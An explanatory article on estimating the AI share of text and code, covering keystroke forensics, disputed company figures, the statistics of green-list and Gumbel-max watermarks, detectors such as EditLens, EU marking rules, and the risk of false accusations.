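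Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, also tested whether a classifier could distinguish genuine composition from copying and from several kinds of forged timing, using typing data from 4,971 writers. Given one genuine session and one fake, it would rate the genuine one as more genuine 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anybody, and Condrey warns that the method may work worse for people writing in a second language, people with motor impairments and people typing on phones.

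Pasting is easier to catch. Davalos and Zhang simulated sessions in which people paste in nearly a whole document and then edit it lightly, and their classifiers detected almost all of them. The classifiers still caught pasting in smaller chunks 82.5% of the time. They wrongly flagged only 1 of the 1,447 real writing sessions and 1 of the 219 real programming records. But Davalos and Zhang concede that someone who retypes the text at a natural pace would escape a check based only on timing.

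Some writing platforms now combine a replay of the session with automatic checks. *Humanly* (2026) describes one that issues certificates of how a document was produced. In tests where people tried to fool it, its detector could distinguish typing by hand from typing by a program. This doesn't show that the person composed the text, since someone who carefully types out an AI's essay by hand can pass it off as their own.

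Honest writers can also look suspicious, for instance if they dictate or paste in a draft from another program. Davalos and Zhang think a flag should start a conversation with the writer and never count as proof of misconduct.

### What "90% of our code" counts

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified it to "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim in October 2025. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into a shared codebase. Only a minority of teams reached 90%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to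 90%.

Redwood Research relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check its estimate. But both percentages could be right. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI, and the AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. The AI wrote 50% of the merged lines and 90% of all 5,000 lines.

Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish an official figure for how much of its code AI had written and explain exactly how it was measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly did this. As of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged to production, measured as the share of lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

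Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. For example, if 1,000 merged lines included 800 by Claude, 150 generated by other software and 50 typed by engineers, Claude's share would be 80% of the total but 94% of the lines written by Claude or a person. Anthropic doesn't explain who gets credit for a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then edited.

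The more recent figure of over 90% came from documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. It refers to the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). A contribution could be a line, a commit or a whole merged change. Claude's share may well have grown since May, but we can't tell by how much from the two figures unless they count the same thing. The leaders' broader estimate had already reached 90% when the count of merged lines was just over 80%.

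The AI's share also depends on when the lines are counted. In the payment case, the agent generated 170 lines and the engineer added 50, so the AI's share of generated lines is 77%. Its share of merged lines is 75% if it gets full credit for the edited ones. If the shop's engineers replace 40 of the agent's lines with their own over the next six months, its share of surviving lines falls to 55%. A company that wants to know how much AI code it depends on needs the share of surviving lines, while a company tracking how its engineers work might prefer the share of generated lines.

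Even a consistent count of lines can exaggerate the AI's part. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason could be that AI code is wordier. METR cites an experiment from early 2025 in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI. If AI code today were wordier than human code by the same factor, an AI that wrote 80% of the lines would provide only about 61–77% of the functionality. The factor may be different for newer models.

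The AI's share can also rise without the AI taking over any of the work people used to do. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and an agent now adds 900 lines of charts and dashboards that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI then writes 90% of the code, although the engineer does as much of it as before. Redwood Research makes a similar point about easily produced, low-value code and considers the AI's share of code a poor measure of how much faster engineers have become.

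### Wording and ideas

All these methods trace wording, so they miss ideas that pass between a person and an AI without shared wording. Suppose the engineer asks the agent for a plan for the retries, closes the window and types all 200 lines from memory. The AI's volume share is 0%, even though it supplied the plan and even if that plan failed to mention duplicate charges. If the engineer instead dictates every decision (wait two seconds, try three times, and reuse the same charge number so that nobody pays twice) and the agent types the code, the AI's volume share is 100%.

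In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor, tried to measure both who typed the words of an essay and who caused its changes. Zach wrote the essay with Claude and saved 26 versions of it, along with the full conversation. Tracing the words through these versions showed that Claude had typed 72% of the final text, Zach 26% and an outside editor 2%. Zach and Claude then recorded who had caused each of the 83 substantive changes, and attributed 87% of them to people. For example, Claude found the letters of two scholars with opposing views and wrote every word of the passage about them, but only because Zach had named both scholars in an instruction.

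The 87% figure is much less reliable than the 72%. It comes from a single essay, and the two main contributors classified the changes themselves. It gives every change the same weight, and it leaves out the choices Claude made in the first draft, 41% of which survived. It can also be hard to tell who caused a change. Zach noticed that some letters didn't support the job titles the essay gave their writers. Claude fixed this, then checked the other people quoted and found two more with the same problem. Nobody asked for those later corrections, but Claude might never have made them without Zach's remark.

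Recording who asked for each change is still worthwhile, because the final text doesn't show this and people don't reliably remember who contributed what. But the person asking may have got the idea from the AI. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studies how an AI assistant that makes opinionated suggestions affects people's ideas as they write about social media. Its logs show when each suggestion appeared and whether the writer accepted, edited or ignored it. If a writer ignores a suggestion but later makes the same argument in different words, edit tracing will credit the whole argument to the writer.

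## Estimating the AI share from a watermark

Logs and edit tracing both depend on records kept during the work, but a watermark can provide evidence without them. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the AI's developer adds to text as the model generates it. Anyone with the developer's secret key can test for the pattern. It lies in the choice of words, so copying and pasting doesn't remove it and readers don't notice it.

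Suppose the online shop has a manual page of 1,000 tokens that an engineer and the coding agent wrote together, and nobody recorded who wrote what. The agent's developer tests the page and finds a clear watermark, so the agent almost certainly wrote some of it. The test can also show how much the agent wrote, but only with some kinds of watermark.

### Green-list watermarks

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list scheme in 2023. The program that generates the text goes through four steps for each token:

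1. It computes a hash from the secret key and the last few tokens.
2. It uses the hash to split the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. The split looks random, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce it again. The green part contains a fixed fraction γ of the vocabulary, often half.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) uses δ = 2, which makes the factor about 7.4.
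4. It draws a token at random from the adjusted probabilities.

Someone with the key can repeat the first two steps for a finished text and count its green tokens. People who write without the key use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. For a text of n tokens, G of them green, the z-score gives the distance from chance in standard deviations:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The manual page has 620 green tokens, compared with the 500 expected by chance, so z = 120 / 15.8, or about 7.6. Fewer than one in a trillion pages written without the watermark would score that high.

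However, z measures how sure we can be that a text has a watermark, and it grows with the length of the text. A 4,000-token manual with the same 62% of green tokens would score about 15, although the agent's share of it might be no larger.

Calculating the share requires another number, the rate μ at which the agent's own tokens are green. If ε is the AI's share of the tokens, then

green fraction = (1 − ε)γ + εμ

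The table shows four combinations that all produce 620 green tokens.

| Green rate of the agent's tokens | Green tokens from the agent | Green tokens from the engineer | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 620 of 1,000 | none | 100% |
| 75% | 360 of 480 | 260 of 520 | 48% |
| 90% | 270 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 30% |
| 100% | 240 of 240 | 380 of 760 | 24% |

Leaving aside random variation, the count shows only that the agent wrote at least 24% of the page.

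The green rate is hard to know because it depends on how much choice the model had. If the green tokens have half of the probability before the boost, the model picks a green one 88% of the time with δ = 2. The rate is lower when one token has 99% of the probability, as in the middle of a fixed phrase. The model picks a green token almost every time if that token is green, but still picks that token 93% of the time if it is red. Since the token is equally likely to be either, the green rate is about 53%, barely above chance. A tester who has only the finished page doesn't know the prompt or the model's probabilities, so they can't work out the average green rate for the agent's part.

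### Gumbel-max watermarks

The Gumbel-max scheme, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. The key and the preceding tokens produce a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If P is the model's probability for a token, the program picks the token with the highest value of

U^(1/P)

Suppose the model gives "shop" a probability of 0.6 and "store" 0.4, and the key produces 0.5 for "shop" and 0.7 for "store". The scores are 0.31 and 0.41, so the program writes "store". With different preceding words, the key would produce different numbers. Over many positions, the program picks each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it.

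A tester with the key recomputes U for each token in the text. For the engineer's tokens, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 10% of the values are below 0.1. The agent's tokens tend to have high values. If the agent was choosing between two equally likely words, the program picked the one with the higher number, so the chosen word's U is below 0.1 only when both numbers are, which happens 1% of the time. Each token gives the tester a value on a continuous scale, whereas the green-list scheme gives only a yes or a no.

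### Which watermarks can reveal a share

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, worked out when a tester can recover the share from these values. They treat the text as a mixture. If F(x) is the fraction of all values at or below x, then

F(x) = (1 − ε)F₀(x) + εF₁(x)

The aim is to find ε, the share of tokens that are watermarked. F₀ describes tokens without a watermark and is known in advance. F₁ describes watermarked tokens and depends on the model's probabilities, which the tester doesn't know.

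Li and colleagues prove that the AI share can't be estimated from a green list if the tester has no other information about the agent's green rate. Every value is either green or red, so the equation has one known number, the green fraction, and two unknowns, the share and the agent's green rate. The rows of the table above predict exactly the same data, and a longer text would only make the 62% more precise. Statisticians call such a share non-identifiable. In simulations, the standard method of choosing the values that make the data most likely settled on a wrong share even with a great deal of data.

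The proof still allows a developer to calculate the share if it kept the probabilities the model used for this page, or had good reason to think that the agent's green rate on similar pages also applied here.

With a continuous value the share is identifiable under mild conditions. The lower the cutoff x, the rarer watermarked tokens become below it compared with ordinary ones, so the lowest values come almost entirely from tokens without a watermark. The simplest estimator counts them:

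ε ≈ 1 − F(x) / F₀(x)

Suppose the manual page has a Gumbel-max watermark and 60 of its values are below 0.1. A page written entirely by the engineer would have about 100, so the estimate is 1 − 60/100, or 40%. This is slightly too low because a few of the agent's tokens also fall below 0.1. If 1% of them do, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.06) / (0.10 − 0.01), or 44%. A cutoff of 0.01 would need less correction, but only about ten tokens on a human-written page would fall below it, so random variation would affect the estimate far more.

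Li and colleagues' second estimator makes this correction using watermarked text from a comparable open-source model. Their third uses all the values instead of only the low ones and gives the most weight to those that best separate the two kinds of token. The best weights depend on the unknown share, so the program starts with a guess, calculates a share, adjusts the weights and repeats until the share stops changing. Li and colleagues also prove that, if the sample text is a good match, no other estimator based on the same values can do much better.

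One of the mild conditions is that the model never gives the next token a probability of 1. Such a token would carry no trace of the watermark, because the program would pick it whatever the key produced. A probability of 0.99 is almost as bad, since about 9.7% of the values would then be below 0.1, compared with 10% for human text.

### How large the errors are

For their main experiments, Li and colleagues used three open-source models to extend 500 news-like documents and 500 scientific papers by 500 tokens each. The program applied the watermark at each token with a set probability, so they knew roughly what share of the tokens was watermarked. They compared their estimators with a method that labels each token as watermarked or not and then averages the labels. The table gives the average error for the Gumbel-max watermark, in percentage points. Lowering the model's temperature setting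 makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, which leaves less room for chance.

| Text | Temperature | Best estimator | Labelling each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-like | 1 | 0.4–0.5 | 19.5–26.3 |
| Scientific | 1 | 1.1–1.7 | 23.6–27.5 |
| News-like | 0.7 | 2.6–7.5 | 8.2–12.3 |

The experiment scattered watermarked tokens at random among the others, which made them hard to find with the token-labelling method. Real documents often contain whole paragraphs from an AI, which are easier to find.

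The smallest achievable error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so halving it takes four times as much text. For a 500-token document with half its tokens from an AI that was always choosing between two equally likely words, Li and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 5 percentage points. An estimate of 50% for one essay would therefore be no reason to treat it differently from an essay at 45%.

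This matters for rules with a threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that an institution might allow 10% AI content in a legal brief and 50% in homework. They acknowledge that the share of tokens doesn't reflect how important each token is, and that 10% of a text could be critical.

### Finding the AI passages

If the agent wrote one continuous passage, a tester can look for that passage instead of testing the whole page. Suppose the page's 1,000 tokens include 100 consecutive ones from the agent, and 90 of these are green. The whole page has about 540 green tokens and a z-score of 2.5, which would be weak evidence. The passage alone has a z-score of 8.

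The tester doesn't know where the watermarked passage begins or ends. The most direct solution is to test every possible stretch of text, but the number of stretches grows with the square of the text's length. Testing so many also makes it more likely that one will score high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* offers a faster search and tests it on long texts that are 10% watermarked.

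Other methods look for where the statistics change. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) finds one change, splits the text there and repeats the search on each part until it finds no more. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) criticises this approach for treating the start and end of a passage as unrelated changes. Its algorithm, WISER, looks for intervals in which the statistics depart from their normal level and then return to it.

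Adding up the lengths of the passages gives an AI share. This can work even with a green list, because the impossibility proof doesn't use the order of the tokens. If 100 consecutive tokens on a 1,000-token page are 90% green and the rest are 50% green, the agent probably wrote those 100 tokens, or 10% of the page. But if an engineer rewrites every third word of the agent's draft, there are no unbroken passages by the agent to find. Li and colleagues note that it can be possible to estimate the overall share even when the agent's individual tokens can't be located.

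### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Editing one token can erase the watermark from several, because the key's number for each token depends on the tokens before it. If the engineer changes a word, the tester computes the wrong numbers for the next few words as well.

Suppose each number depends on the four preceding tokens, and the engineer replaces a random 5% of the tokens in a fully AI-written text. A token keeps its signal only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A perfect estimator would therefore give an AI share of 77%, although the AI wrote 95% of the tokens. If the engineer instead replaced 50 consecutive tokens out of 1,000, only those and the next four would lose their signal, and the estimate would be about 95%.

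Li and colleagues tested random edits to fully watermarked text. With the Gumbel-max watermark, their best estimator was off by 0.1 percentage points after substitutions, 0.2 to 0.8 after insertions and 3.8 to 6.6 after deletions. These errors are measured against the share of tokens whose signal is still intact (77% in the example above), so they don't include the gap between that share and the 95% that the AI wrote.

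Paraphrasing changes far more words. If a paraphrase replaces half the tokens at random, only 0.5⁵ of the signal survives, about 3%. Actual paraphrases leave some phrases whole, so more of the signal may survive, but these experiments didn't include paraphrasing or translation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that paraphrasing, translating, heavily editing, or mixing Claude's text with other writing can leave it without a detectable mark.

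When an AI translates a text, the watermark can overstate the AI's share of the content. If an engineer writes a manual in German and Claude translates it into English, the whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every English word, although the content is the engineer's. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), if a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can be only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detectable.

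### Which companies watermark text

Anthropic lists 19 Claude models whose text now carries a watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and tested on part of Gemini's traffic.

Li and colleagues didn't test SynthID-Text, so their results don't show how well it would work for estimating the AI share. Anthropic doesn't claim that it can be used this way. A test with the key can only estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. It also can't detect text from another company's model, so if the engineer wrote half the manual with Claude and half with ChatGPT, the test would miss the ChatGPT half.

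OpenAI was further behind with text when it published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which describes extending its provenance measures to text as work in progress. It already used SynthID watermarks for images. According to the European Commission, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the same EU code as Anthropic, but a signature doesn't show that a company's text watermark is already working.

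### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

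Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and published in June. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. For most content, the code requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

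Signatories must make their marks robust to paraphrasing and to translation into another language and back, as far as technically feasible. The code sets no minimum score. It also lets companies restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may be misleading. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for such groups. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service. This would help with a manual written with two companies' models.

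Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, material that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic and needs a mark, unless the AI did only standard editing or didn't substantially alter what the person supplied. The mark doesn't have to indicate the AI's share. Under the code, a detector can optionally report what proportion of the content the provider's system generated or changed, and where.

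The duty does not cover source code or comments that are an integral part of it. The payment change would therefore need no mark, but a manual page written by the same agent would. Anthropic watermarks the output of Claude Code anyway, but code usually has to be exact, so the model makes fewer free choices that can carry the watermark.

Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. The AI's share doesn't affect this duty either. Even text that an AI wrote in full needs no label if a knowledgeable person has examined its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

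## Estimating the AI share from the finished work alone

If the shop's manual page has no watermark and nobody recorded who wrote it, the writing itself is the only evidence. Language models favour certain words and phrasings, so a program can estimate how heavily an AI shaped one text, or what share of a large collection shows signs of AI writing. The estimate for a collection is usually more reliable, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular page.

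### Training a detector to predict a degree

Most older detectors only classify a text as AI-written or not. A graded detector estimates the extent of AI writing or editing from the text alone. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts how much an AI changed a person's text. Three of its four authors work for Pangram, which sells AI detectors.

The detector's training data came from reviews, stories and articles that people had written before language models became common. Three commercial models edited these texts, following instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to rewriting everything. A program calculated how much each edited text differed from its original. The detector, itself a language model, learned to predict that number from the edited text alone, because a teacher or editor normally has no original to compare it with.

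The calculated change therefore serves as the true degree of AI editing. One way to calculate it uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Thai and colleagues treat a distance d of 0.03 or less between the two lists as human writing, and 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated. In the simplest version of the training, the target rises evenly in between:

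target = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

If the engineer writes the manual page and the agent's revision is at a distance of 0.06 from it, the target is 0.25. This doesn't mean that the AI wrote a quarter of the words, because it could have replaced most of them with synonyms and barely changed the meaning. Thai and colleagues argue that when an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, nobody can attribute individual words to either, since both contributed to every sentence.

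Three people who read a lot of AI text tested this measure by comparing pairs of edited texts and choosing the more heavily edited one in each pair. Agreement among them and the measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table shows how well three detectors classified texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. For each category, the F1 score combines the share of its texts that the detector found with the share of the detector's labels for that category that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

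| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's earlier yes-or-no detector | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

Edited text is the hardest category for all three. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that its 14 measures of style miss some of the clearest signs of AI editing, such as the word "notably", which was 27 times as common in edited text as in human text. EditLens takes the words themselves as input, so it can detect these signs.

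Within the edited category, EditLens scores rise with the amount of editing. On a separate set of AI-polished texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the edit distance from the original, compared with 0.62 for Pangram's earlier detector, which gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. Thai and colleagues also tested nine commands in the writing assistant Grammarly. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" produced some of the highest. If someone has an AI summarise their own report, the summary may therefore get a high AI score even though all the ideas are theirs.

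### Words and windows

A single score also hides where the editing happened. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate two things for each word: whether an AI edited it, and how much the edit changed. They then multiply the share of words edited (Q) by the average strength of those edits (M):

S = Q × M

Suppose an AI lightly rewords 100 of the 200 words on a manual page, with an average strength of 0.2. The result is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. On another page, it leaves 180 words alone and adds a new 20-word sentence, at the full strength of 1. The AI wrote a tenth of the finished page, so the result is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. The two results are the same, even though the new sentence might wrongly promise customers that the shop can never charge them twice.

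Given one edited word and one unedited word, MixDetect rates the edited one as more likely to have been edited in 88.5% of such pairs. It is much worse at estimating how much a replacement word differs from the original, with a correlation of 0.38. It can't mark deletions, because deleted words don't appear in the finished text.

Commercial tools often work with longer passages. The position-paper track of NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, let authors use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and checked submissions with Pangram's detector. The detector cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged.

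With these windows, 28.2% of the papers scored 100%, but with windows of about 100 words, only 2.2% did. A large window counts in full even if an AI wrote only part of it, while a small one gives the detector less evidence. On ten papers that ChatGPT wrote, the average score fell from 100% with large windows to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. The detector can also miss small contributions. In the track chairs' tests on ten short passages, it never flagged a passage if an AI had written 20% or less of it. These scores are therefore poor estimates of volume share, and the chairs caution that a score of 100% doesn't mean an AI wrote all the text.

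### The mixture formula

Estimating the AI share of a whole collection doesn't require a verdict on any single text. If a is the share of sentences that an AI wrote, then for any word

observed rate = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

Solving for a gives

a = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences, and 2% of the sentences in a journal. The AI share is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. In practice, researchers use many words at once and choose the share that makes the observed frequencies most likely. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses this method and cites earlier tests in which the error was below 3.5%.

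The formula has the same form as the one for green tokens, and a similar weakness. Researchers can get the human rate from texts written before ChatGPT, but they usually get the AI rate by asking a model to write or rewrite samples. If the journal's authors used a different model or different instructions, and only 3% of their AI sentences contain the marker word, the same journal has an AI share of 50%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated the AI share at 35% and 18%.

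Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the AI rate to 100%, its maximum, instead of estimating it. This gives the lowest possible AI share. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with 33% predicted from the trend before ChatGPT. If that prediction is right, at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%, of the abstracts had some AI help.

A single marker word gives a weak bound on the share of AI-assisted papers, so the method counts papers that contain at least one word from a large set of markers. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of these words, so the bound is close to the real share. In simulations with a known share, the method was off by less than 2 percentage points.

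### Estimates for papers, peer reviews and code

With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 had some AI-assisted writing. A paper counts even if AI wrote only a small part of it. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Earlier studies put the 2024 figure at 12–16%, largely because they used the gap between the observed and predicted rates (17 points for "these") as the estimate, without the division this method uses. For 2024, this method gives 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers.

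For peer reviews, the best-known figures come from running a detector on each review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that Pangram's EditLens detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown: 43% fully human, 22% lightly edited by AI, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram's detector to compare two rules at ICML 2026. It classed 52% of reviews as human-written where the conference banned AI and 37% where it allowed limited use, although only 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

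Counts like these need correcting for the detector's errors, which the mixture formula can do with flagged texts in place of the marker word. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an open version of EditLens in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10% of 10,000 webpages from July 2026. The model also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 80% of AI pages, the corrected share is (10 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 11%. The correction matters more for .edu and .gov sites, where the model flagged only about 1% of pages in 2026, many of which could be false alarms.

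Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written from human-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). Their human examples were mostly from 2018. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

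An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that US programmers contributed to GitHub, a site for sharing code, by December 2024, compared with 24% for Germany and 12% for China. The version published in *Science* puts the US share at 29%. The study's classifier would not reproduce the 72% that character tracing gave for the payment change, because it labels each function as either human-written or AI-written. It was trained on functions written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI.

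More recent studies of code mostly look for traces that coding agents leave, such as an agent's name on a commit. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, in the projects it followed, commits with such traces grew from 1.6% of human and AI-attributed activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22–29% of projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. The second figure is higher because a project may count as an adopter after a single agent commit. Both figures miss agents that leave no trace. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents almost everywhere in its sample of new projects and suggests that much of their activity remains undetected.

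### From a collection to one sentence

Even a perfect population estimate gives little evidence about one text. In the journal with a 20% AI share, an AI would have written 2,000 of every 10,000 sentences. The marker word would appear in 120 of those and in 80 of the 8,000 written by people, so a sentence with the word is 60% likely to come from an AI. For each of the 9,800 sentences without it, the probability is 19%, close to the original 20%.

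A detector roughly works by combining many words, which helps with a long text. But the 20% is the same for every author in the journal, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Text that an AI only polished

Many rules allow people to use AI to polish their own writing. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on 14,700 texts that AI had polished to varying degrees, and found that the detectors often flagged a text as AI-generated after minimal polishing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same problem in Arabic.

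Newer commercial detectors do better but still make this mistake. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier. Language models polished them, expanded their main points or wrote new reviews of the same papers. The table shows how often two detectors labelled a review "AI" rather than "mixed" or "human".

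| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The human reviews were already public and may have been in the detectors' training data, so the real error rates could be higher.

Pangram reports far lower error rates from its own test of EditLens on peer reviews from 2022. The model labeled about 1 in 1,000 human reviews as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and none as fully AI-generated. This is consistent with the 0% in the table, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because nobody had polished those reviews with an AI.

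The NeurIPS chairs tested Pangram's detector on ten passages that an AI had proofread or copy-edited, and it flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to rule out a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of such passages would still flag none of the ten about three times out of four.

Saha and colleagues argue that the 21% figure for ICLR probably includes reviews that an AI wrote only in part. Human-written reviews polished by an AI can't explain much of that figure, because even if they made up 40% of all reviews, misclassifying 3.1% of them would add only 1.2 percentage points. I think reviews that an AI wrote up from a reviewer's notes on the main criticisms matter more. The detector may correctly classify their wording as AI-generated, but measuring what the reviewer supplied would require the notes.

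Yes-or-no counts can also be too low. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) says its figures probably underestimate AI assistance, because they mainly capture reviews with little human editing.

### One accused reviewer

Suppose a conference allows AI polishing but forbids AI-written reviews, and Pangram's detector labels one reviewer's work "AI". The probability that the reviewer broke the rule depends on how many others did. The table applies the error rates above to 10,000 reviews, including 4,000 that humans wrote and AI polished.

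| Reviews labelled "AI" | If 5% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 492 of 500 | 98 of 100 |
| Polished by AI | 124 of 4,000 | 124 of 4,000 |
| Written without AI | 0 of 5,500 | 0 of 5,900 |
| Chance that an accused reviewer broke the rule | 80% | 44% |

Both columns use the same detector and the same label. At the conference where few people cheat, most of the people flagged are innocent. The detector would still wrongly flag 124 people at the conference where cheating is more common.

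### New models, second languages and disguised text

Detectors perform worse on text that differs from their training data. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on text from a language model it had not seen in training, its average F1 score over the three categories fell from 90.4 to 85.0. On emails, also absent from training, it scored 86.6.

Marker words can also go out of date. Bestvater and colleagues found that the share of .com pages flagged by the detector rose from 6.6% to 9.4% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the frequency of the AI words they listed fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 words on recent pages.

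Human writing also changes, and people may pick up words from AI text or deliberately avoid them. If the human rate for the marker word in the journal example has risen from 1% to 1.5% since ChatGPT, the AI share is (2 − 1.5) / (6 − 1.5), or 11%, and the original estimate of 20% was almost double the correct figure. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation becomes less certain every year. They believe changes in human writing are still small compared with the effect of AI editing, and note that over 70% of respondents in one mid-2025 survey said they used AI to help with writing.

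Estimates of the AI share can be too high or too low for people writing in a second language. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran a mixture estimate on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, and still got an average AI share of 4.4%, with about 9% for the United States and 0–1% for Russia. American authors were more likely to use words now common in AI text. The same benchmark overestimated AI use in English-speaking countries in 2025 and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil and Japan. Using a separate benchmark for each combination of country and field removed most of the false differences.

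Detectors that judge single texts may lead to more false accusations against second-language writers if more of these writers use AI to polish or translate their work. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority had AI help, compared with 37% from countries with one.

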